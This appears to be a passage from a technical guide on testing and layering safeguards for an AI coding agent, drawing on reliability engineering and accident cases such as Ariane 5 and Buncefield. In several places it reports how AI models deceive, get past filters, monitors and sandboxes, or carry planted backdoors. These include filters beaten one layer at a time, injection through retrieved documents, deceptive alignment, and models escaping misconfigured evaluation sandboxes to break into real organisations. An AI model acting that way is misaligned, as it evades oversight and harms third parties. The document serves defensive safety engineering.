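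The gain in robustness is also uncertain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of revealing one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field, against the latest design. The paid testers also found none that drew detailed answers to all eight questions from the design with two successive classifiers, but experts outside that programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

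Most of the 198,000 attempts were steps in a search, so the one vulnerability found does not give a failure rate that would justify putting the filter in ONR's Class 1. An attacker who has found a working method, which took 30 hours in this case, can use it repeatedly until somebody notices. The figures also apply to questions about weapons, so they don't measure how well a filter would find passwords in a coding agent's output.

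According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers test each of these safeguards separately to find its weaknesses, then test them together under realistic conditions, because safeguards that work alone may fail in combination. They consider how easily someone could get around a safeguard, whether another would back it up, and how it performs in different settings. Internal teams, outside red-teamers and researchers do the testing, along with people paid through bug bounties for finding flaws. Some developers have begun using the results to estimate the remaining risk. The Forum is describing its own members' emerging practices, not an independent standard.

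### Human approval and approval fatigue

When an agent needs approval, the harness pauses, shows a person the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. The person may have information the agent lacks, such as which database is live. But a coding agent can generate hundreds of approval requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Most commands deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. For better evidence, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session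 and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

A distracted reviewer adds very little to a good automated check. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 89 per cent of them. Human reviewers had caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6 per cent.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, and an engineer would probably take more care with their own company's database. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. But even if real engineers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss almost half.

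People also avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with OpenAI's Codex, where frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits. OpenAI's alternative is a separate agent that reviews any action that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user had three decisions to make instead of 720.

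Automated reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for approval. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the missed cases, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The reviewer and the agent may also share blind spots if they are similar models. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

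Human judgement seems to work better on larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, though it doesn't show that they reject the right ones.

### What process safety expects of an operator

In the fuel tank case, an operator's response to an alarm was credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. Testers who caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands would reduce the number that got through by a factor of only about 1.2.

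To earn more credit, a company first has to say what it expects of the person. In *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*, Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025) draw on their experience as HSE inspectors in the North Sea. They report that offshore operators generally have performance standards for equipment but rarely for critical human tasks. Most operators' management systems don't explain how to write such a standard or how to check that people meet it. Norwegian rules explicitly cover human tasks, yet inspections there revealed similar gaps.

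Bunn, Dunford and Marshall recommend a format with six parts, taken from a white paper by a professional body for human factors. For the engineer who approves the coding agent's changes, it might look like this (the figures are only illustrations):

- Threat and goal: stop any change that would leak data or damage the live product.
- People: name who reviews the change, who decides and who takes over when they are away.
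- Competence: the reviewer knows the repository and the packages it uses.
- Timing: the review finishes before release, and the reviewer has at least ten minutes for it.
- Success: the reviewer catches at least 19 of every 20 planted bad changes.
- Surrounding work: nobody reviews more than 15 changes a day.

The last line could be hard to meet. If each of the agent's 2,000 weekly runs produced a change and ten engineers shared the reviews, each engineer would have 40 to review every working day. The company would need to hire more reviewers, let the agent do less, or have software approve the low-risk changes.

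The inspectors also recommend safety critical task analysis, which breaks a task into steps to find how each could go wrong. For example, an engineer reviewing a change might open it, read the edited lines, check any new packages and then accept the change. The analysis should reveal that the engineer could easily skip the package check, because the screen may show only a package's name and not its code.

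### Verdicts for the coding agent

Trained behaviour is a supporting safeguard for keeping source code and passwords inside the company. If the agent started obeying an attacker, the firewall and the agent's narrow access rights would still block most ways of sending them out. For harm the agent can do with its permitted access, trained behaviour may be the only safeguard, which would make it principal under the removal test. There is too little evidence to rely on it in that role, so the company should narrow the agent's access or add another safeguard. The company could rely on it if independent assessors could explain why the model behaves well and measure how often it doesn't, and if their findings held for new versions.

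The content filter is also a supporting safeguard for the coding agent. But for a public chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon, the harm comes from the answer itself, which a sandbox cannot contain once the user has read it. The filter is therefore the chatbot's principal safeguard, provided the developer keeps control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are freely available, and run it without the filter.

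Approval of individual commands, as engineers usually do it, should count for almost nothing as a safeguard, and an automated reviewer should take over most of it. Human approval of changes to the live product is a principal safeguard as long as reviewers have few enough decisions, enough time and a record of catching planted bad changes. If they miss more than about one in ten, the company should rely mainly on something else, such as a gradual release that software reverses automatically when errors rise. That would not catch a change that leaks data without raising errors, so the company would still need a separate check for leaks.

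## When several safeguards are really one

A company that doesn't fully trust any of its safeguards can add more. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers do this deliberately, combining measures in training, in the product and after release.

The argument for using several safeguards is that the chance of all of them failing together can be much smaller than the chance of any one failing. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 5 per cent of dangerous actions, and that their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. Harm occurs only if all three miss the same action, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If the misses are not independent, the true chance can be far higher.

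### The formula for a shared cause

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for controlling generative AI, adds a shared cause to the calculation. Let g be the chance that one cause defeats every safeguard at once:

joint miss probability = g + (1 − g) × the product of the separate miss rates

The separate miss rates apply only when the shared cause is absent. If g is 1 per cent, the three safeguards together miss 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01 per cent. That is about 81 times the figure for independent safeguards.

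| Safeguards, each missing 5% | All miss, if independent | All miss, if g is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0006% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1.0000% |

The second safeguard helps a lot and the third helps a little, but neither adding more safeguards nor lowering their miss rates can bring the total below g. If the company halved all three miss rates, the total would fall only from 1.01 to 1.00 per cent, whereas halving g would bring it to 0.51 per cent.

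A fault that disables every safeguard for less than four days a year is enough to produce a g of 1 per cent, so the figure may be less pessimistic than it sounds. An attacker who can tell when the fault is present will succeed more often than this average implies.

Eslamimehr presents the formula as an upper limit, because a shared cause may leave some safeguards partly working. Still, a company using this model to claim a joint miss rate below some target must first show that g is below that target. To reach one in 1,000, where ONR's Class 1 begins, it would need a g no higher than one in 1,000, however many filters it had.

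If the company knows nothing about g, it can safely claim only that the safeguards together miss no more than the best of them does alone. It can measure the correlation between two safeguards' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If two safeguards each miss 5 per cent, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the rate at which both miss from 0.25 to 1.2 per cent.

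### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having different people write the same program. In N-version programming, several teams work from one specification, and the computer runs all their programs and uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports Knight and Leveson's test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on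 a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th version they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

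The detailed results are more useful for choosing a backup. Version 8 failed 323 times, and the table compares three programs from the other university as possible backups.

| Possible backup | Failures on its own | Failures together with version 8 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | 427 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 3 |

Version 20 failed every test that version 8 failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 22 was the least reliable of the 27 programs, yet it gave correct results in almost 90% of the cases that version 8 got wrong. A company choosing a second monitor should test it on the cases the first one misses, because its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how many of those it will catch.

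About half of all the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places even without talking to each other.

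Knight and Leveson conclude that engineers cannot assume that versions of a program will fail independently just because people wrote them separately. They do not claim that their experimental result holds for all software, or that N-version programming never works. The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

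On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was on standby as a backup. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the backup, provided the backup was working. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software.

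Much of that software came from Ariane 4. One part aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running. On Ariane 5's flight path, it tried to convert a number that was too large for the new format, and the engineers had not protected this conversion against errors. The unit then reported a failure and shut down, as its specification required. According to SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*, the main computer could not switch to the standby because the standby had stopped for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle.

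Shutting down a unit that reports an error makes sense if the likely cause is a random breakdown, such as a damaged circuit, because the other unit is probably fine. The Inquiry Board found that engineers in the Ariane programme habitually planned only for random hardware failures. Here the hardware in both units was working, and a third identical unit would have shut down too. In the formula, g was practically 1 on this flight path.

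The corrective measures therefore focused on the shared cause. The European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996) lists switching off the alignment function after lift-off, no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault, and reviewing how the rocket handles double failures.

An AI company would be mistaken to count three copies of one monitor as three safeguards. The copies are useful if a server crashes, but a command that gets past one copy will probably get past the others.

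### Training techniques with the same weaknesses

AI developers also combine several techniques to make a model behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compare seven such techniques against seven failure modes, conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. They first note that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided.

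Three of the techniques are cheap enough for developers to add easily: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version in which another AI system gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- The model becomes extremely capable, or improves in a sudden jump, so that its supervisor can no longer judge its work.
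- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developer's aims.
- Narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes the model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into unfamiliar situations.

The three techniques overlap because they all adjust a model that developers have trained in much the same way. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act, differs more from them. Dung and Mai think it would avoid at least four of the five conditions. But it would probably be less capable, which gives companies a commercial reason not to build it. They also see promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which detects and changes a model's internal representations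 of concepts such as honesty.

These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their summary table and discussion are also inconsistent in places, for example on whether representation engineering would work on a deceptive model. But their main point about the three cheap techniques is plausible, and it implies that a company should count the coding agent's trained behaviour as one safeguard, however many techniques its developer used to produce it.

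### Errors that models and people share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models to measure how often they make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

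Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. When they used one model to judge others, it favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own. This is worrying for a company that uses one AI model to check another, although the exact figures will not carry over to monitors that read an agent's commands. Both papers mostly used ordinary test questions, and developers have since replaced the models they tested.

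A human reviewer can also miss the same dangers that a model misses. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated classifier missed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and software.

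### What an agent's safeguards share

To find shared causes, the company can apply the removal test to whatever several safeguards have in common, including the support services they depend on. For the coding agent, it should start with these six:

| Shared by several safeguards | What one failure could do | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An input that fools the agent also fools the monitor and the content filter | A monitor built on another developer's model, plus fixed rules that use no model |
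| Cloud account | One stolen administrator password lets an attacker change the sandbox, the firewall and the monitor | A separate account for the firewall, closed to the sandbox's administrators |
| Identity system | A forged identity passes every access check; an outage locks staff out of the stop control | An emergency credential that works without the usual login |
| Log pipeline | The monitor and the people investigating an alert lose the same records | A second copy that the firewall writes directly to another store |
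| On-call team | One exhausted engineer approves a bad change and then misses the alert about it | Different people for approval and response; an automatic pause |
| Supplier | One faulty update alters the agent, the monitor and the filter on the same day | Staggered updates |

The base model is the hardest of these to separate. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) warn against adding up layers in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, first because layers built from one model family fail together, and second because filters can share a blind spot for a language. If neither the input filter nor the output filter can read Telugu in Latin script, miss rates measured in English are useless for an Indian company.

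Someone could also plant a shared weakness on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. If the agent and its monitor use the same base model, the phrase might affect both.

Some shared failures are harmless. An outage at the cloud provider may stop the sandbox and the monitor, but it also stops the agent. The company should worry about failures that disable safeguards but leave the agent running.

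An inspection should count safeguards separately for each kind of attack, because a layer adds no protection against an attack that doesn't pass through it. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with made-up detection rates for a system that combines a model's own refusals, an input filter and an output filter. In their example, 6 per cent of malicious instructions typed by a user succeed. When the instructions are in a document that the model retrieves, 42 per cent succeed, mainly because the document doesn't pass through the input filter.

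An attacker can also defeat layered filters one at a time. Suppose each of three independent filters lets through one attempt in 100. Beating all three at once by luck takes about a million attempts. An attacker who can tell which filter stopped each attempt may be able to work past them in turn and need only about 300. The company can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever filter acted, and by suspending accounts that collect many refusals.

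### Diversity and separation

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem since they began replacing wired control equipment with computers. Using several identical computers protects a reactor if a part in one of them breaks, but a single software fault could stop them all. In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy requiring designers to analyse such failures. If a failure could disable a safety function, the designer had to provide a different way to perform that function, or another function that gave adequate protection, and document why the same fault was unlikely to affect this backup. The Commission also wanted control-room displays and manual controls that were independent of those computers. It has since allowed designers to use risk analysis to justify other solutions in some cases.

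The policy allowed the diverse means to be ordinary equipment outside the formal safety systems, as long as its quality was sufficient. This keeps costs down, and the same approach would suit an AI company. For example, the backup for a sophisticated monitor could be a fixed limit on how much data the agent may send in an hour. The limit would miss most attacks, but a clever prompt could not change it.

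Diverse systems also need a safe response when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe how two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed greatly. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. The coding agent could likewise pause when two monitors disagree. Pausing would not protect against a mistake that both monitors share, because both would judge the unsafe action to be safe.

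Separation means keeping a failure or an attacker in one part of the system from reaching another. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a design with two language models. The first reads untrusted documents but has no permissions. It passes a structured summary to the second, which can use tools but never sees the documents. In their illustration, this reduces the success rate of attacks through retrieved documents from 42 to 4.2 per cent. They warn that if an attack gets through the summary, the two models are equivalent to one layer, so the company has to restrict what the summary can contain.

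Both remedies cost money. N independent programs cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write. But if one model writes every version, the versions may share even more faults than the students' programs did.

Two monitors also produce more false alarms than one. If the coding agent's second monitor raises as many as the first, and either can pause a run, staff will have to handle about 40 a week instead of 20. The company could require both monitors to agree before pausing a run, but then a dangerous run would continue if either monitor missed it.

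### The case against adding layers

OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that people praise layering too readily. He points out that failures can be correlated, and that a capable attacker may get through any number of weak defences with little extra effort. Ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs, for example, will not stop a government that has found unknown flaws in the software, and one very secure layer would be better than several weak ones.

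More layers also make a system harder to understand. They can interfere with each other, and each one gives an attacker something else to attack. A monitor, for example, may need to read every repository and every log, so an attacker who takes it over gains more access than the agent had. Knight and Leveson similarly point out that the extra components needed for hardware redundancy can make the whole system less reliable.

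False confidence may do more damage than complexity. Supporters of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting would make up the difference, and that testing could become cheaper. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. If the versions share faults, a company that follows this advice ends up with worse software and fewer tests to reveal the faults. An engineer at an AI company takes the same risk by accepting a weak filter because there are four more behind it.

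Work on one layer also leaves people less time for the others. A commenter on OscarD's post wrote that safety engineers do not think of layering as a choice between one strong barrier and several weak ones, because even a great barrier needs a backup. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so somebody has to choose. He also worries that AI safety researchers may build many small defences because the central problem, giving a very capable AI system the right aims, seems too hard.

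He is right that similar, weak layers are a bad investment. By the formula, a single safeguard that misses 0.5 per cent of dangerous actions is better than three that each miss 5 per cent and have a g of 1 per cent. But the company could be wrong about the strong safeguard. If there is a 2 per cent chance that it has an unknown hole that lets everything through, its overall miss rate is about 2.5 per cent. A backup that misses one action in ten would reduce this to 0.25 per cent, provided that it doesn't share the hole and the attacker can't keep trying. Because nobody can be sure how strong a safeguard is, even a strong one needs a backup, and a mediocre backup is worth having if it is different enough.

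This argument supports one or two different backups, not a long chain of filters. Before adding a safeguard, the company should run dangerous test cases through the existing ones and see how many of the cases they miss are caught by the new one. If it catches few, the company should instead spend the money on improving a principal safeguard or removing a shared cause of failure.

The coding agent has two network blocks, one in the sandbox and one at the edge of the company's network. If one cloud account controls both, the company should treat them as one safeguard. The first step is probably to separate them by moving the edge block to another account with a different administrator. This would probably do more good than adding another content filter.

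## How software safeguards differ from physical ones

The company has to keep testing its two network blocks because both could stop working without anyone noticing, however well it separates them. Most of what engineers know about testing safeguards comes from valves, pumps and switches. Some of it applies to software, but software fails for different reasons.

| | A shut-off valve | A software safeguard, such as a firewall |
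|---|---|---|
| Usual causes of failure | Corrosion, wear and dirt; mistakes in design or installation | Mistakes in design or settings; changes to the software or to what it depends on |
| Identical copies | Wear out at different times | Contain the same faults |
| Design | Engineers add spare strength | One wrong character can remove the protection |
| Testing | Slow, and may interrupt production | Fast and automatic, but the possible inputs are endless |
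| Inspection | Rust and leaks are visible | A dangerous setting looks much like a safe one |

A valve will probably still hold if its steel is slightly weaker than specified, but an access rule has no such margin, because a single asterisk in it can grant access to every repository.

### Random and systematic failure

A random failure happens when a part breaks at a time nobody can predict, usually through wear, heat or corrosion. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in how people specified, designed, installed, configured or used something, and it happens again whenever the same conditions occur.

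Suppose an operator watches 1,000 valves of one type for a year and five stick. Another valve of that type, doing similar work, has about a 0.5 per cent chance of sticking within a year. This estimate is reasonable because each valve corrodes separately, so 1,000 valves provide 1,000 pieces of evidence.

Suppose 1,000 companies run the same version of a firewall with the same settings, and its code mishandles one unusual address format. All 1,000 firewalls will let addresses in that format through, just as both of Ariane 5's identical units failed on the same number. If nobody has used the format yet, 1,000 firewalls without a failure provide no more evidence about this fault than one would.

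A firewall can still have a failure probability, but the chance comes from the demands on it. If one forbidden connection in 10,000 uses an unusual form of address that the firewall misses, the firewall fails once in 10,000 demands. At a company where an agent uses that form of address every hour, the same code fails every hour. A firewall's failure rate would therefore describe the traffic as much as the firewall, so a failure rate measured on valves has no direct counterpart in code.

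The distinction is less clear for a monitor built on a language model. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same result. A language model may pick its words partly at random, so the monitor can block a command once and allow the same command the next time.

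Even without that randomness, nobody can list in advance the inputs on which a trained model will fail. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for ONR, describes such failures as systematic in principle but more practical to treat as if they happened by chance.

A company that tests a monitor with planted cases can estimate its miss rate, but it needs a separate estimate for each kind of attack. ONR's *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023) gives the example of a control system that performs 100 different actions and fails once a year. Its operator cannot assume that each action fails once a century, because one action may cause all the failures. Similarly, a monitor that catches 99 per cent of planted cases, spread evenly over 100 kinds of attack, may miss one kind every time.

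### How software stops protecting without wearing out

Software on a working machine keeps behaving the same way until something is changed, but people rarely leave it alone. An update may change how a firewall reads its rules, or an engineer may add an exception for one urgent job and forget to remove it. The firewall can also become ineffective because of a change elsewhere, for example when an approved package site starts accepting uploads.

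IET's guidance therefore recommends configuration control, which means recording and managing every change to data, operating systems, outside code and development tools, as well as to the company's own software. A company that tracks only its own code would miss the package site.

Small faults can accumulate faster than people find them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused some training runs to train on a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid. In April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. In that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. It reinstated these only after fixing them, and each fixed environment needed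 a new certification. A company's safeguards run on the same sort of frequently changed software as these training environments, so a similar review would probably find faults in the safeguards too.

A safeguard can also become inadequate even if nobody changes it. A stronger model may escape a sandbox that held the old one, and an attacker may learn a technique that didn't exist when the company bought its firewall. A valve can also become inadequate if somebody installs a more powerful pump upstream, but engineers can read the new pressure on a gauge and compare it with the valve's rating. A company has no equally reliable measure of how good a model is at escaping, and its firewall has no rating to compare with that measure.

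### What a run of clean tests can show

Earlier sections used the rule that n tests without a failure support a failure probability below about 3/n. To see where it comes from, let p be the probability that the safeguard fails on one demand. If the demands are independent, the chance that it passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company then looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

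(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean demands, p is about one in 1,000. A safeguard that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, which is what "95 per cent confidence" means here. It does not mean a 95 per cent chance that the safeguard is good enough, because that would also depend on what the company knew before the tests.

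The table compares a fire pump that staff test once a week with a software test that takes ten seconds.

| Failure probability to support | Clean demands needed | Time for the pump | Time for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 7 months | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 years | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 58 years | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,800 years | 35 days |

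Pump operators avoid a 58-year wait by combining results from many similar pumps and drawing on their understanding of how pumps wear. Software testers can collect results quickly, but they have more trouble meeting the conditions that make those results meaningful.

Test results support a claimed failure rate only if the tests are independent and somebody would notice a failure. Sending the same forbidden request to a fixed rule 3,000 times counts as one test. If the safeguard fails once, the company needs about 4,700 tests in total to support a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000.

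The hardest condition to meet is that the tests represent real demands. If the tests leave out a kind of demand that makes up 1 per cent of real use, the safeguard might fail every time it occurs, and 3,000 tests without a failure would support an upper bound of only about 1.1 per cent on the failure probability. Testers leave out situations they have not thought of. Anthropic had audited its models before the evaluation incidents it disclosed in July 2026, but had not realised how badly they might behave. It has since added a test in which the task is deliberately misconfigured and has no permitted solution.

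With a conventional program, testers can partly make up for missing cases by testing the limits of a rule. If the agent may upload at most 10 megabytes, they try slightly less and slightly more, and can usually infer from the code what happens at other sizes. Adelard warns that this doesn't work for most trained models, which can fail far from any limit a tester would think of. People also have to judge many of the results, so 3,000 tests of a language model may take far longer than eight hours.

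Experience in service gives even weaker evidence than the table might suggest. Under ONR's guidance, an operator whose complex control system has run for two years without a failure can assume a rate of 0.5 failures a year. By the reasoning above, two years without a failure rule out only rates higher than about 1.5 a year. ONR's figure is more a sensible planning assumption than a statistical limit, and it makes the operator rely mainly on something other than the control system. A company whose coding agent has worked for a year without trying to leak anything could similarly plan for one attempt a year, but it should not assume there will be none.

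### Why the result lapses after a change

The results of the 3,000 tests apply only to the version and operating conditions that the company tested. If one update in 50 silently disables the safeguard, the average failure probability immediately after an update is about 2.1 per cent, even when the previous version failed only once in 1,000 demands. Almost all of that risk comes from the update, and the old tests provide no evidence about it.

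If an engineer changes one rule in a conventional firewall, an impact analysis can identify which other parts the change affects, so only those need retesting. Adelard considers such predictions infeasible for trained models in all but the simplest cases. Even the order of the training data can significantly alter the result, and retraining a monitor to catch one attack may cause it to miss another that it used to catch. The company should therefore rerun all the planted cases after the monitor's model changes. It may also need new cases if the agent's work has changed, because the old ones might no longer resemble real demands.

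### Why it fails against an attacker

The 3/n rule assumes that demands arrive by chance, as overfills do at a fuel depot. An attacker chooses them.

Suppose the company's content filter lets through three in every 10,000 dangerous requests. The company's claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands would be true, and the filter would have about a 41 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 random tests. But an attacker who tries 10,000 random requests has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. They can then repeat that request, and the filter will fail every time. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably find a working request sooner.

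Testing is still useful here, but the company should measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how often a random request succeeds. If skilled testers try for 200 hours and fail, the company has some evidence about how the filter would hold up against people with similar skills and tools. That result can become outdated even if the filter never changes, because a better attack may appear the next month.

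### Three faults that nobody noticed

Physical and software safeguards both have latent failures. In three cases, the fault was present well before anyone needed the safeguard, and a better check would probably have found it.

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England. *Buncefield*, a report on the causes by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites, describes how the tank's gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. while petrol was still flowing in. The gauge's three alarms all relied on that reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it also failed. The petrol formed a vapour cloud that exploded just after 6 a.m. and injured more than 40 people.

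The switch was less than 18 months old and had not worn out. It had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position. The maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. After periodic tests, they left the lever either in a position that disabled the switch or free to fall into that position. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, adds that nobody had formally assessed the change to a new type of switch, and that maintenance tests showed it working while operating staff said otherwise.

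Looking at the lever would have revealed the fault only to someone who understood what the padlock did. A better check would have been to leave the lever as it would stay in service after the test, then raise the level sensor to see whether the alarm sounded. ONR's requirement to prove that equipment works before returning it to service is meant to catch this kind of fault.

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting rams on the seabed, was supposed to seal the well. Either of its two control pods should have been able to trigger the ram that cuts the drill pipe. The US Chemical Safety Board later found wiring faults in both. In one pod, a fault had drained the battery needed in an emergency. In the other, two coils that operated a valve opposed each other,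 and the pod probably worked only because a flat battery had disabled one of them. The ram then failed to seal the well because the pipe had buckled.

Routine tests had not revealed the faults in the pods, because operating the preventer with power from the rig doesn't show what it will do when that power is lost. To find the faults, the crew would have had to cut off the rig's power and signals, run the emergency sequence on each pod alone, and test every battery and coil separately. A pod tested only as a whole might have passed despite its faults, because one was hiding another.

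The third case happened during evaluations of AI models, before public deployment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the company's models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environments, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the connection was open.

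A test connection from inside each environment to an outside address would have revealed the fault within seconds. Anthropic also says that monitoring the logs in real time could have helped. Anthropic could not rely on the victims to alert it, since the two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

This case also shows why a systematic fault has no useful average failure rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. But that figure mostly depends on how often a model in a misconfigured environment looked for targets outside it. Where the connection was open, nothing blocked network access, so the safeguard would have failed every time it was needed.

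### Testing the part that matters

The tests at Buncefield and Macondo exercised only part of what the safeguard had to do. In a simpler example from ONR, a technician tests a float switch by pushing the float under the liquid, which may not reveal that the float's lever sticks. Changing the liquid level is a better test because every part then has to move as it would in service.

Many convenient software tests check a safeguard's rules without checking whether the agent's activity still goes through the safeguard. For example, an engineer can use a firewall's management program to check whether a rule would block an address, and get the right answer even if the agent's traffic no longer passes through that firewall. Trying to connect to the address from the agent's sandbox tests both the rule and the route.

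ONR also expects operators to test their test equipment. For the coding agent, the company could remove a network rule from a copy of the system and run the test script there. If the script still reports success, it is faulty, and its earlier passes are not evidence that the rule worked.

### When testing does harm

At Buncefield, the test itself left the switch disabled. Maintenance on other equipment can also disable a safeguard, as it did with the perimeter alarm at a nuclear site. ONR attributes such mistakes to poor supervision and to teams planning their maintenance separately. Under its security principles, operators should be able to test security equipment without losing any security function.

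In software, staff may set a monitor to record commands without blocking them, so that a test doesn't interrupt the agent, and then forget to turn blocking back on. They may also exempt a test account from the firewall. These settings would be safer if they expired automatically and staff then confirmed that the monitor blocks a forbidden command. ONR expects operators to specify the minimum equipment that must stay in service during maintenance, and to tell operating staff what is unavailable. The company could apply this by never disabling both network blocks at once.

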